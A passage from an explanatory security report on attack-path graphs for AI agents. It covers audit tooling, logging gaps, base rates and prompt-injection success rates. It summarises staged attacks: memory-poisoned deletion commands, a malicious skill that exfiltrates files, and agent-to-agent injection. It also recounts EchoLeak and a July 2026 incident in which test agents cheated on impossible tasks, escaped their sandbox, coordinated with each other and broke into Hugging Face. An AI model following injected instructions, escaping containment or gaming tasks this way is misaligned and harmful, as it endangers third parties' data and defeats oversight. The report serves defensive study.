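| Permission on record | The builder's account reads the customer database | The builder's account could open the payroll folder but hasn't |
| No permission on record | The builder's account reads a database that the graph says it can't reach | No evidence of a connection |

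An event may have no matching permission because the permission changed, the collector missed it, or the software attached the event to the wrong account. An attacker may also have found a way around the permission check, and software that discards such events as errors would discard the evidence of that attack.

A used edge doesn't show an attack, since daily reads of the database are normal for the builder's account. Refused requests need a separate label, because they show only that someone tried the route.

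A graph of permitted edges contains many routes that nobody has taken, but limiting it to used edges would leave out routes that an attacker could be the first to take. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026) describes KuTIE, a system that builds its graph from observed calls between services. It attaches a scanner's findings to those services using a map that matches the scanner's names for them to the names in the call data. By default, KuTIE collects five minutes of calls, so a sample taken in the afternoon would miss a customer export that runs at two in the morning.

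Knowing which edges are in use is especially helpful for repairs, because removing a used edge may break something. Shaikh tested whether a language model wrote better security fixes when KuTIE supplied the live connections and related account permissions. A fix counted as correct only if it cleared the finding and kept the service working. On 25 findings whose repair depended on the state of the running system, the extra context raised the share of correct fixes from 11.1% to 78.0%. It made no difference on six findings whose repair didn't depend on that state. Some of the gain is due to how Shaikh chose the 25 findings, since a correct fix for each needed a value found only in the running system. KuTIE also ranks attack paths, but the study did not measure how well.

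### When the records don't match

Suppose the builder also made a reporting agent, which runs under the same account and exports the customer table at about 2:01 every night. The database log doesn't show which agent made the 12,000-row query. Matching by time could attribute the routine export to the helpdesk agent, leading to a false report of theft, or attribute a real theft to the reporting agent and hide it. Giving each agent its own account would solve the problem. The tool could also add the run number to each query as a comment, if the database logs query text.

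If the platform's records have no run number, the software must work out which ticket led to the query. If the agent was handling four tickets at 2:01, a random choice would be wrong three times in four. An email address that appears in only one of the tickets and matches the outgoing email might narrow the choice. Until such evidence is found, it is safer to keep all four links and mark them as uncertain than to pick the ticket nearest in time.

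Permissions may also change between the event and the scan. If access was removed in that time, the event has no matching edge, and if access was granted, a path looks possible when it wasn't. The software should compare each event with the last snapshot before it and the first one after it. If the two snapshots agree, the permission was probably the same at the time of the event, although someone could have changed it and changed it back. If they differ, only a change log can show when the permission changed.

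That log may be incomplete, as Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) illustrates. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log certain changes to an agent's authentication, sharing or conversation logging, nor did it log the publication of a new version. An attacker with editing rights could have removed the login, turned off conversation logging, published the agent and extracted its data as an anonymous user. Microsoft fixed all four gaps in October. In later tests, Datadog found that changes to authentication and conversation logging again appeared in the log only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem.

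### Agent-BOM

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, published in May 2026, presents Agent-BOM, a graph that joins an agent's configuration to its runtime records. The name refers to a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts. The paper defines the graph as

B = (A, V, E, α),

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges between nodes, and α a function that attaches security attributes to parts of the graph. These attributes include where a piece of text came from, how far to trust it, and whether a user confirmed an action.

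The nodes form two layers. The static layer contains what the agent has before a run, such as its model, standing instructions, tools, skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains what happens during a run. An outside input leads to a goal, a context, reasoning, a decision, an action and an observation of the result. Four families of edges connect the nodes:

| Edge family | What it connects | Helpdesk example |
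|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | An agent and its parts | The agent has an email tool |
| Runtime evolution | One stage of a run and another | The ticket's text enters the context |
| Cross-layer binding | A stage of a run and the tool or memory it uses | An action calls the email tool |
| Cross-agent propagation | One agent and another | The agent passes a refund request to a second agent |

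This structure has separate edges for permitted and actual tool use. A "loads_tool" edge records that the helpdesk agent has the email tool, and an "invokes" edge records that an action called it. Identities and roles can be nodes or attributes of other nodes, but no edge type represents an account's access to a database, so the company would have to add the builder's access from its permission graph.

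An audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts: a starting point, a backward search, a forward search and a set of conditions. The paper gives one rule for each of the ten risks in OWASP's list for agents. Its rule for tool misuse would apply to the helpdesk theft as follows:

1. The audit starts at the email tool.
2. The backward search goes through the action, the decision and the context to the stranger's ticket.
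3. The forward search finds an observation that the email left the company.
4. The conditions are that the call contained dangerous values, that untrusted text influenced it, and that its effect went beyond the original task.

If a mail gateway had blocked the email, the last condition would apparently fail and the rule would not report tool misuse. A company would need another rule to detect attempted thefts. The conditions also require judgement about what belongs to the task, so the graph needs an accurate record of the user's request.

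The researchers built Agent-BOM as a plugin for OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model. The plugin collects tools, instructions and settings before a run, and model calls, tool calls and file access during it. It also records how OpenClaw assembles the model's context, which helps connect outside text to a later action.

They then staged four attacks:

1. An attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the command in long-term memory, and in a later session it retrieved the command and deleted the workspace.
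2. The researchers installed a malicious skill that posed as a weather service. It read sensitive files, sent their contents to an outside server and deleted local data. The researchers had also edited the agent's memory so that the skill would run at the start of each session.
3. In a system with one planning agent and two executor agents, an attacker altered the goal sent to one executor. That agent took on the wrong role and passed the altered task to another agent.
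4. A malicious agent told a second agent to send emails without asking the user to confirm them. The second agent stored this as a user preference and later followed it when the user asked for an email.

Agent-BOM reconstructed all four. In the first, it started from the deletion command in the tool's input, traced the command back to long-term memory, and then found the outside text from the earlier session.

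The scenarios show that the graph can represent these attacks, but not how well Agent-BOM would work in ordinary use. The researchers knew what each attack looked like, and their rules covered the same OWASP categories as the scenarios. Every scenario contained an attack, so the tests give no false-alarm rate. A rule that flagged every outgoing email would also have caught the fourth attack, but it would be useless to a helpdesk because it would flag every legitimate email too. The researchers themselves scored Agent-BOM against other kinds of record, such as logs and software inventories, and gave it full marks on all six audit questions. In the later comparison by Yao and colleagues, Agent-BOM found the injected text less often than AgentTracer.

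The design also assumes that nobody can tamper with the system that collects and stores the records, which is a strong assumption when an agent can run commands on its own machine. The fake weather skill could delete local data, and a similar skill might delete or alter a log on the same computer. Any deleted events would be missing from the graph, and the audit might stop at a harmless-looking step. Sending each record to a separate system immediately would reduce this risk, although malicious code could still interfere with the collector before it sent anything.

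### Microsoft's registry, logs and alerts

Microsoft documents many of the fields needed to join its own records. In the Agent 365 registry, an agent can have an agent ID, an Entra ID, a blueprint ID and an ID from the platform it was built on. Microsoft also provides an observability ID, which links the agent to its activity data. This data goes into Microsoft Defender's CloudAppEvents table, where analysts can search for agent runs, model calls and tool calls.

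The names of these identifiers can mislead. The registry describes its Entra ID as an object identifier, but Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*, which documents the activity data, defines "agent id" as an application identifier and explicitly not the object identifier. The two values differ for an ordinary application, so an analyst who compared the two fields might find no match for the same agent.

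Joining an agent's registry entry to its activity can take several steps, as shown by a query that Robbe Van den Daele published in July 2026 and that KQL Search reproduces in *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info*. The query extracts the observability ID from the agent's latest registry entry or, if that field is empty, uses another identifier from the raw registry data. It then searches seven days of activity for the same value. Agents with no match are dropped from the results, so an empty result could mean either that the agent did nothing or that the join failed. The query also compares the week's events with only the latest settings, although Microsoft keeps older snapshots that could show the settings at the time.

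Agents on employees' own computers need a different query. KQL Search's *Hunt for local AI Agent activity with Agent Info* gets these agents' observability IDs through Microsoft's exposure graph, a separate record of the company's systems and the connections between them.

In the activity data, a run is one user message and the agent's reply. The steps of a run share a trace number, and most also record which step started them. Microsoft calls the conversation ID the "primary join key for a run", but a conversation can contain many runs. In the examples in Microsoft's *Agent observability*, the conversation ID is the ID of a personal chat, which could go on for months. Joining on it alone might connect an instruction from March to an unrelated email in June. But it could also reveal a delayed attack that the trace numbers would split into separate runs.

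Copilot Studio sends its agents' activity to this system automatically, but Microsoft lists several gaps:

- It records only sessions in which the user has logged in.
- It leaves out agents that serve several organisations and agents whose names have more than 42 characters.
- It shortens long tool inputs, tool results and replies.
- It removes sensitive data from messages and from tool inputs and results.

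The first gap is serious for attack paths because an analyst could mistake a lack of records for a lack of attacks. For example, if the company offered the helpdesk agent as a public chat page with no login, its sessions would leave no records in this system, and the permission graph might show a clear path with no suspicious events on it.

The last two gaps could remove evidence that an investigator needs. Copilot Studio may cut short the result of a 12,000-row query, and it might remove the recipient's address from the email tool's input if it classes the address as sensitive. The mail server's log would still have the address, so the company should keep that log as well.

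Developers who send activity data from their own agents can lose it without noticing. If nobody in the company has the required licence assigned, Microsoft discards the data but still returns a success code. If a run has no record of its top-level step, its other steps appear in the CloudAppEvents table but not in the admin centre or Defender's ordinary activity views. The server rejects data whose agent ID doesn't match the sender's. This makes it harder for one agent to record actions under another's name, but it doesn't prevent a compromised agent from sending false records about itself.

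Microsoft Sentinel, Microsoft's central security-monitoring product, has a common format for events from different vendors' agents. Microsoft says the format lets analysts correlate behaviour across platforms without learning each platform's format. Every event must have a start time, an end time, a product and a vendor. The ID of the agent that acted is only recommended, and the IDs for the session, user and tool are optional. Records from two platforms can therefore follow the format and still have no join key in common.

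Since 1 July 2026, alerts for Copilot Studio agents have used the Agent 365 logs. On the same date, Microsoft moved events from Agent 365's real-time protection rules out of the alert list and into the BehaviorInfo table, so an analyst who joined only alerts to a path would miss them. Existing Agent 365 rules that blocked actions also stopped blocking that day, until an administrator recreated them under a new policy system. An investigator examining an event from July therefore needs to know which version of the rule was in force.

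When suspicious activity has raised no alert, Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* recommends searching the raw events to trace what an agent did over a chosen period. The evidence for a joined path is therefore available, but the analyst may have to assemble it. Microsoft's announcement of attack-path analysis and threat detection for agents, *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Innovations at Ignite 2025* (Algedik, 2025), presents them as parts of one product but does not explain how an alert is attached to a step in a path.

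Zenity's *Predicting Agent Risk Isn't the Same As Proving It* makes a stronger claim for the company's own product, which it says combines identity, data and behaviour into complete attack paths and then checks which ones an attacker could follow. It calls these paths "proven", but gives no test data, error rates or description of the check. Each path gets a risk score from 0 to 100. The same input always produces the same score, but that score could still be wrong. The default view shows only complete paths, so one missing edge could hide a real attack path from a busy analyst.

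### Why most alerts can still be false

Even when the evidence is joined perfectly, most alerts can be false because attacks are rare. In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless sessions. It produces 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are real.

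The company then keeps only alerts from agents on a possible path. Suppose those agents account for 80% of attacks and 5% of false alarms, and that the detector works equally well on all agents.

| Alerts kept | Real | False | Share that are real | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Agents on a path, with 5% of false alarms | 7.2 | 50 | 12.6% | 72% |
| Agents on a path, with 40% of false alarms | 7.2 | 400 | 1.8% | 72% |

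In the second row, analysts have about one-eighteenth as many alerts to read, and about one in eight is real, but the company catches 72% of attacks instead of 90%. The additional missed attacks are on agents whose paths the graph doesn't show, perhaps because it leaves out a ticket queue that strangers can write to.

The third row may be closer to real deployments. Agents on possible paths tend to read outsiders' messages and have broad access, so their normal work may set off more alarms than other agents' work does. If they cause 40% of the false alarms, the filter misses just as many attacks, and more than 98% of the alerts left for analysts are still false.

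The benefit depends on the ratio between the share of real attacks the filter keeps and the share of false alarms it keeps. At 80% and 5%, the filter multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 16. At 80% and 40%, it only doubles them. A company can estimate the false-alarm share from its own history, but it may have seen too few attacks to estimate the other. Using the paths to decide which alerts to read first would therefore be wiser than deleting the alerts outside them. In the second row's case, the 950 or so deleted alerts would include about two real attacks.

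Stefan Axelsson made the general point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). In his example, a system produces a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful such a detector can be.

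### Signals with a common cause

Requiring several signals to agree could solve this problem if the detectors' errors were independent. Suppose one detector flags bulk reads, another flags attachments sent outside the company, and a third flags activity at unusual hours. Each catches 90% of the attacks and raises false alarms in 1% of harmless sessions. With independent errors, all three would catch the same attack in about 7.3 of the 10 cases, on average. They would all raise a false alarm in only about 0.1 of the 100,000 sessions, so almost every triple alert would be real.

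Now suppose that half of each detector's false alarms come from scheduled exports, which read many records and email them to contractors overnight. Because the same exports set off all three detectors, about 500 harmless sessions would produce triple alerts, and only 1.4% of all triple alerts would be real.

The joined graph can also make one fact look like several. Suppose a scan shows that the helpdesk agent uses its builder's stored credentials, the permission graph has an "acts as" edge from the agent to the builder, and the database log shows activity by the builder's account. An analyst might count these as three warnings, but all three result from one setting and would appear even without an attack. Defender, the Microsoft 365 admin centre and Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, also all display activity from the same Agent 365 data. Finding the email in all three is no stronger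 evidence than finding it in one, because an error in the original record would appear in all of them.

Pieces of evidence are more independent if different systems produced them and no single innocent explanation would account for them all. In the helpdesk case, the mail server's records and the ticket's text meet both conditions, because a scheduled export could explain the 12,000 rows but not their delivery to an address from a stranger's ticket.

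## Tests of whether predicted paths can be carried out

An attack path in a graph is a prediction that a company can test by having someone attempt the attack. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) reports such a test of MulVAL, a logic-based tool for ordinary networks.

### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

The researchers set up eight fictitious organisations with 199 target machines in total. Nexpose, a commercial scanner, listed the known flaws on each machine. MulVAL used that list and the firewall rules to predict which machines an outsider could fully control. In November 2012, two teams of Swedish defence specialists attacked the networks for 48 hours with publicly available tools and took full control of 40 machines.

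| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to take over | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible to take over | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if MulVAL had called this impossible.

MulVAL was wrong about the 34 "impossible" machines for two reasons. The first was that the attackers used flaws the scanner had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand, MulVAL still predicted only seven of the 34 takeovers. It missed the other 27 because it assumed that an attack over the network gives only an ordinary user's access, while these flaws gave full control. With both errors corrected, it predicted all 40 takeovers, or all but one according to the paper's conclusion. Counting any level of access as a takeover would also have predicted all 40, but MulVAL would then have wrongly predicted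 takeovers of most of the machines that were not taken over.

This was one exercise, and many of its errors came from a single missed Windows flaw, which the attackers used on 24 machines, including at least 18 of the 34. The machines were unusually vulnerable, some having gone without updates for a decade, and the simulated users opened every attachment. A different network or scanner could have given a very different ratio.

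The 34 unexpected takeovers are stronger evidence against MulVAL than the 74 machines it marked as vulnerable that the attackers didn't take over. Each unexpected takeover showed that an attack was possible where MulVAL had predicted it wasn't. The teams rarely tried the exploits on MulVAL's paths, and they might have taken over some of the 74 machines on a third day.

No comparable accuracy test seems to exist for cloud or identity graphs, although *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes attack-graph analysis as standard practice in enterprise security. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI agents attacked a deliberately vulnerable company directory and found two parallel routes to full control. The resulting graph shows what the agents found, so it contains no predictions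 to score and would omit any route they missed. A proper test would record the graph's predictions first, then have testers attack from both the accounts the graph marks as dangerous and those it marks as harmless.

### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that predicts attack paths through an agent and then tries them. The tool needs the agent's code and a safe place to run it.

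1. AgentLens maps the agent's components, such as its tools and memory, and the calls and data that pass between them.
2. It marks possible weaknesses, using public vulnerability records and an AI model's scan of the code. It also marks the agent's guardrails.
3. It searches for paths from something an attacker could control, such as an uploaded file, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command.
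4. A language model writes a test input for each path and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns.
5. AgentLens runs the agent with its usual defences and checks for violations that the researchers defined in advance. Security experts then review the findings by hand.

Lv and colleagues used AgentLens to test five popular coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It marked 535 possible weak points, derived 70 paths from them and triggered 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in the public CVE catalogue. These results are better evidence than the staged attacks used to test ATAG and Agent-BOM, because the researchers did not choose the vulnerabilities beforehand. The number of weak points did not predict the number of paths well. Goose had 303 weak points and 12 paths, while Roo-Code had 31 and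 11.

The researchers compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on Aider and on Langflow, a platform for building agents. AgentFuzz generates test messages automatically, while Agent Audit only scans the code.

| Tool | Confirmed flaws in Langflow | Confirmed flaws in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit also reported problems in Langflow, but some were dummy keys in test files, which are harmless when the agent runs. AgentFuzz produced 30 test messages for Aider, and none reached a dangerous operation.

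Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in the five agents, because no independent list of their flaws exists. In a test on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, it found 15 and raised no false alarms. Its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have seen descriptions of those flaws in training, but found at most two of them in each of three attempts on its own.

Results also vary between runs. Lv and colleagues repeated the Aider test five times, with the same graph but newly written inputs. Four runs triggered seven vulnerabilities each and one triggered eight, so a company that ran the test once could easily miss a real flaw.

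Triggering a vulnerability may be only one step of a theft. In the paper's case study, a project file presents the address of a cloud metadata service, an internal service that can hold a machine's credentials, as a source of documentation. Aider requests the address without checking whether it is internal. The test confirmed that Aider sent the request, but not that any credentials came back or reached an attacker. Aider also asks the user to confirm before it fetches an address. The tester, playing the user, had told it to fetch this one, but a real attacker would need the user to agree.

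AgentLens maps an agent's code but not the permissions of the accounts it uses, so a company would still need its permission graph.

### How often models follow injected instructions

The first step of the helpdesk path depends on whether the model follows the instructions in the ticket. Measured success rates can help a company judge how likely that is, if the test conditions are similar to its own.

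*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, hidden or not, in about 16% of attempts, and the most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. The rates for harmful actions alone are more relevant to a helpdesk agent that works overnight, since nobody is reading its replies at the time.

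In other respects, the competition was easier than a real attack because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They put uneven effort into different models and scenarios. A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in particular scenarios. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded.

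The attack success rate for a single model can depend heavily on the environment in which the agent works. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

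The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models used to write compliance records. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but only 2% of the time when the goal was exfiltration. If the helpdesk agent behaved like the one in the test, using the average for the helpdesk's data-theft path would overstate the risk fivefold.

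A rate attached to an edge should therefore come with the model version, the type of action, the interface, the defences in use and the number of attempts. For the helpdesk agent, the company could record the chance that one hostile ticket works and the chance that at least one works before anyone notices the attack. The second figure may be much higher because anyone can file more tickets.

### Why a failed test leaves the edge in place

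If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each ticket has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A single test would find nothing 98% of the time.

Even after 100 consecutive failed tickets, the true success rate could be almost 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive failures.

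Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The table compares these results with those expected if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

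The gap at 100 attempts probably arises because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. If a model always resisted in a third of situations, no number of attempts would raise the overall attack success rate above two-thirds. A company can't tell from the average whether its agent is in an easy situation or a hard one, so it needs to test that agent.

The formula may fit weaker models better. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts against a small open model were close to independent. It estimated a 99.6% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, or 93.6% if the attacker repeated the same prompt.

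When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so an investigator who resends a suspect ticket needs to do so many times.

Ordinary software controls are easier to test. If the email tool's code rejects every address outside an approved list, it should keep doing so unless someone changes the code or the list. A few careful tests can therefore justify removing the edge from the agent to outside addresses. Hundreds of failed injections, however, can only lower the estimated success rate on the edge from the ticket to the agent.

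### Stronger attackers and newer models

An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than one who sends a fixed set of messages. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes and revised their attacks after seeing how each one scored. The agents attacked models in 100 simulated scenarios, trying to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's request. The table shows how many scenarios had a successful attack when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

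| Model under attack | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

When the attacking agents ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. A company that tested only with those attackers would have recorded an almost perfect result for a model that a stronger attacker could break.

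These figures don't directly measure the risk to the helpdesk. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defences. Most of the actions they tried to trigger were harmless, so a model trained to refuse data theft might resist better. The attacking agents also received a score after every attempt, while an outsider filing tickets sees only the replies. But an outsider could practise on their own agent running the same model and send the company only the tickets that worked.

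Successful attacks can also transfer between models. In the Gray Swan competition, 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Switching models may therefore leave the edge in place, especially if the attacker developed the ticket against a more resistant model.

An update can make a model much safer and still leave the attack path open. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks collected in the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but their own new attacks still worked against Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated common robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. If the helpdesk switches to a new model and tests it only with last year's hostile tickets,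 it will mostly learn that those tickets no longer work.

A newer model isn't necessarily more robust in every use. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark. On Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The company deploying the agent should therefore repeat the test on that agent after each model change and include new attacks.

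Most of these tests measure models in simulated tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty for injections against the agent software that companies use in production. Its results could be more useful for estimating whether an attacker could follow an edge in a predicted path, because they would reflect the protections around the model.

### What a "validated" path has to show

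Security vendors may call a path "validated" after checking one step, running a full attack in a laboratory, or attacking the customer's own systems. The table compares the available descriptions of several products and one research prototype.

| System | Steps executed | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | A check that the entry point is reachable | The customer's cloud |
| Zenity's "proven" paths | No description of the check | No description |
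| ChainGraph | None for its eight-step example path | Synthetic data |
| HackerSec's Yaga | A chain of exploits, by the vendor's account | Systems the customer has authorised |
| Horizon3.ai's NodeZero | Attacks on an internal network | A deliberately vulnerable laboratory |

The last three descriptions come from *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026), which presents ChainGraph, a graph database that an AI agent uses while testing a network. ChainGraph's eight-step path is the result of a database query, which can show that recorded steps fit together but doesn't execute them. Dos Santos regards Yaga and NodeZero as strong evidence that AI agents can carry out long attacks. However, the evidence cited for Yaga is the vendor's own description and benchmark. The NodeZero test comes from an independent academic study, but success in a laboratory full of deliberate flaws doesn't show that a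 particular customer's path works.

A test of a predicted path may fail because of the testing tool's limits, even if an attacker could follow the path. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack tools in a simulated network for a total of 1,700 hours. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, Caldera 7%, and Infection Monkey none, so a company that used only Infection Monkey could have wrongly concluded that every path was closed.

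Vendors' injection benchmarks need similar care. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on business tasks, with attack goals such as data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other benchmarks' failure to breach the model did not show that it was immune. But PromptArmor's tasks do not test a customer's own agent, with its particular tools, accounts and mail gateway.

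A controlled attack on the helpdesk could test the whole path without exposing a real customer's data. The company could add a fictitious customer to the database, file a test ticket from an outside account, and check whether the agent sends that customer's record to an outside mailbox the company controls. The test should use the live agent's permissions and mail gateway, because a copy might have a different execution identity or let through emails that the real gateway would block. It should also limit the agent to the fictitious record, in case the model follows the ticket's instructions more broadly than the tester intended.

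The company could then test the later steps separately, as Muruaga did, by sending the database query and the email directly through the agent's tools. If the gateway blocks the email, attackers can't use that route unless someone changes the gateway's rules. If the email goes through and only the model's refusal stopped the first test, an attack through another ticket might still succeed.

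## What incident investigations established

Investigators usually start from the damage and work out the attack path from surviving records, whereas testers choose a path and try to follow it. Investigators have published detailed accounts of a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel and an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. An older case, EchoLeak, was a demonstration with no known victim.

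### EchoLeak

In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack path through Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. Its answer made the employee's browser send internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

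Aim Labs ran the attack itself, so it could observe every step. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs reported any criminal use. The absence of victims is harder to check than the demonstration, because outsiders can't search the logs where a real attack would have left traces.

A company's permission graph would have shown that Copilot could read both incoming email and internal files. Copilot needs that access to work, so the fix changed its behaviour but no permissions, and the graph would have looked the same before and after.

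### The Vercel breach

In a bulletin of 19 April 2026, quoted in Auxiliar AI's *Vercel security incident*, Vercel traced the breach to Context.ai, which supplied an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and from there reached Vercel's internal systems.

An OAuth token connected Context.ai to Vercel. Such a token lets one service act in a user's account on another without the user's password. According to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Context.ai said the attacker had obtained tokens belonging to some users of an older product and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The published accounts describe stolen credentials and no prompt injection, so a calendar app with the same access would have been just as useful to the attacker.

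Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026) gives dates for the earlier steps.

| Step | When someone noticed it |
|---|---|
| Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer in February | Afterwards |
| An intruder enters Context.ai's cloud systems | In March, when Context.ai blocked the access |
| The intruder obtains users' OAuth tokens | Afterwards, because Context.ai missed it in March |
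| The intruder takes over a Vercel employee's account and reaches internal systems | In April, before Vercel's bulletin |

The first step of the intrusion is the least certain. Trend Micro originally dated it to around June 2024 but later revised this to February 2026, when the malware infected the computer at Context.ai. The revision didn't change the route from Context.ai to Vercel. Vercel could examine its own systems but depended on its supplier for the earlier history. The malware is the most likely explanation for the stolen tokens, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

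Vercel's permission graph could have shown the second half of the path in advance. The employee had given Context.ai's application access to a Workspace account, and that account led to internal systems. Companies can look up such grants, and Borecraft (2026) published the application's identifier so that other Google customers could search for it in their audit logs and lists of connected applications. However, a search of Vercel's graph would have found the path only if it treated Context.ai as a possible starting point. A search starting from an anonymous outsider would have missed it, because the weakness was on a computer that Vercel didn't own.

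Even a complete graph couldn't have shown that someone had stolen the token. If the thief's requests carried the same application identifier as Context.ai's own, an analyst would have needed another clue, such as an unfamiliar network address. The graph would have been more useful earlier, when Vercel could still have limited what the application could reach.

By 24 April, Vercel's investigation had also found a few more accounts affected through Context.ai and a separate group of customer accounts with signs of compromise. *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (Apostol, 2026) describes the second group as an earlier and apparently unrelated breach. An investigator who treated all the suspicious activity as one attack would have drawn a false edge from Context.ai to those accounts.

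### AI agents as the attackers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and it turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat.

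The agents influenced one another, though no outsider had hijacked them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of research at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents gave each other assignments, and the recipients may have treated these as instructions. This resembles indirect prompt injection, because the agents giving the assignments had no authority to do so.

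The main stages, in universal time, were as follows.

| July | Stage | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment | Apparently nobody |
| 9 | Agents take over an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and use it as a launchpad | Apparently nobody |
| 10 | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public | Apparently nobody |
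| 11 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal secrets, and agents later run commands on such servers | Hugging Face's monitoring, to some extent |
| 11–12 | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of servers | Hugging Face's monitoring, to some extent |
| 12–13 | Agents copy private data and code | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from the launchpad and matched them with its own. The agents had full control of the launchpad and could have altered the logs there, so the actions that appear in both sets of logs are the best supported.

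The total is a minimum, since it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. It also includes activity from before the agents got in. Hatagale estimates in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents spent about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

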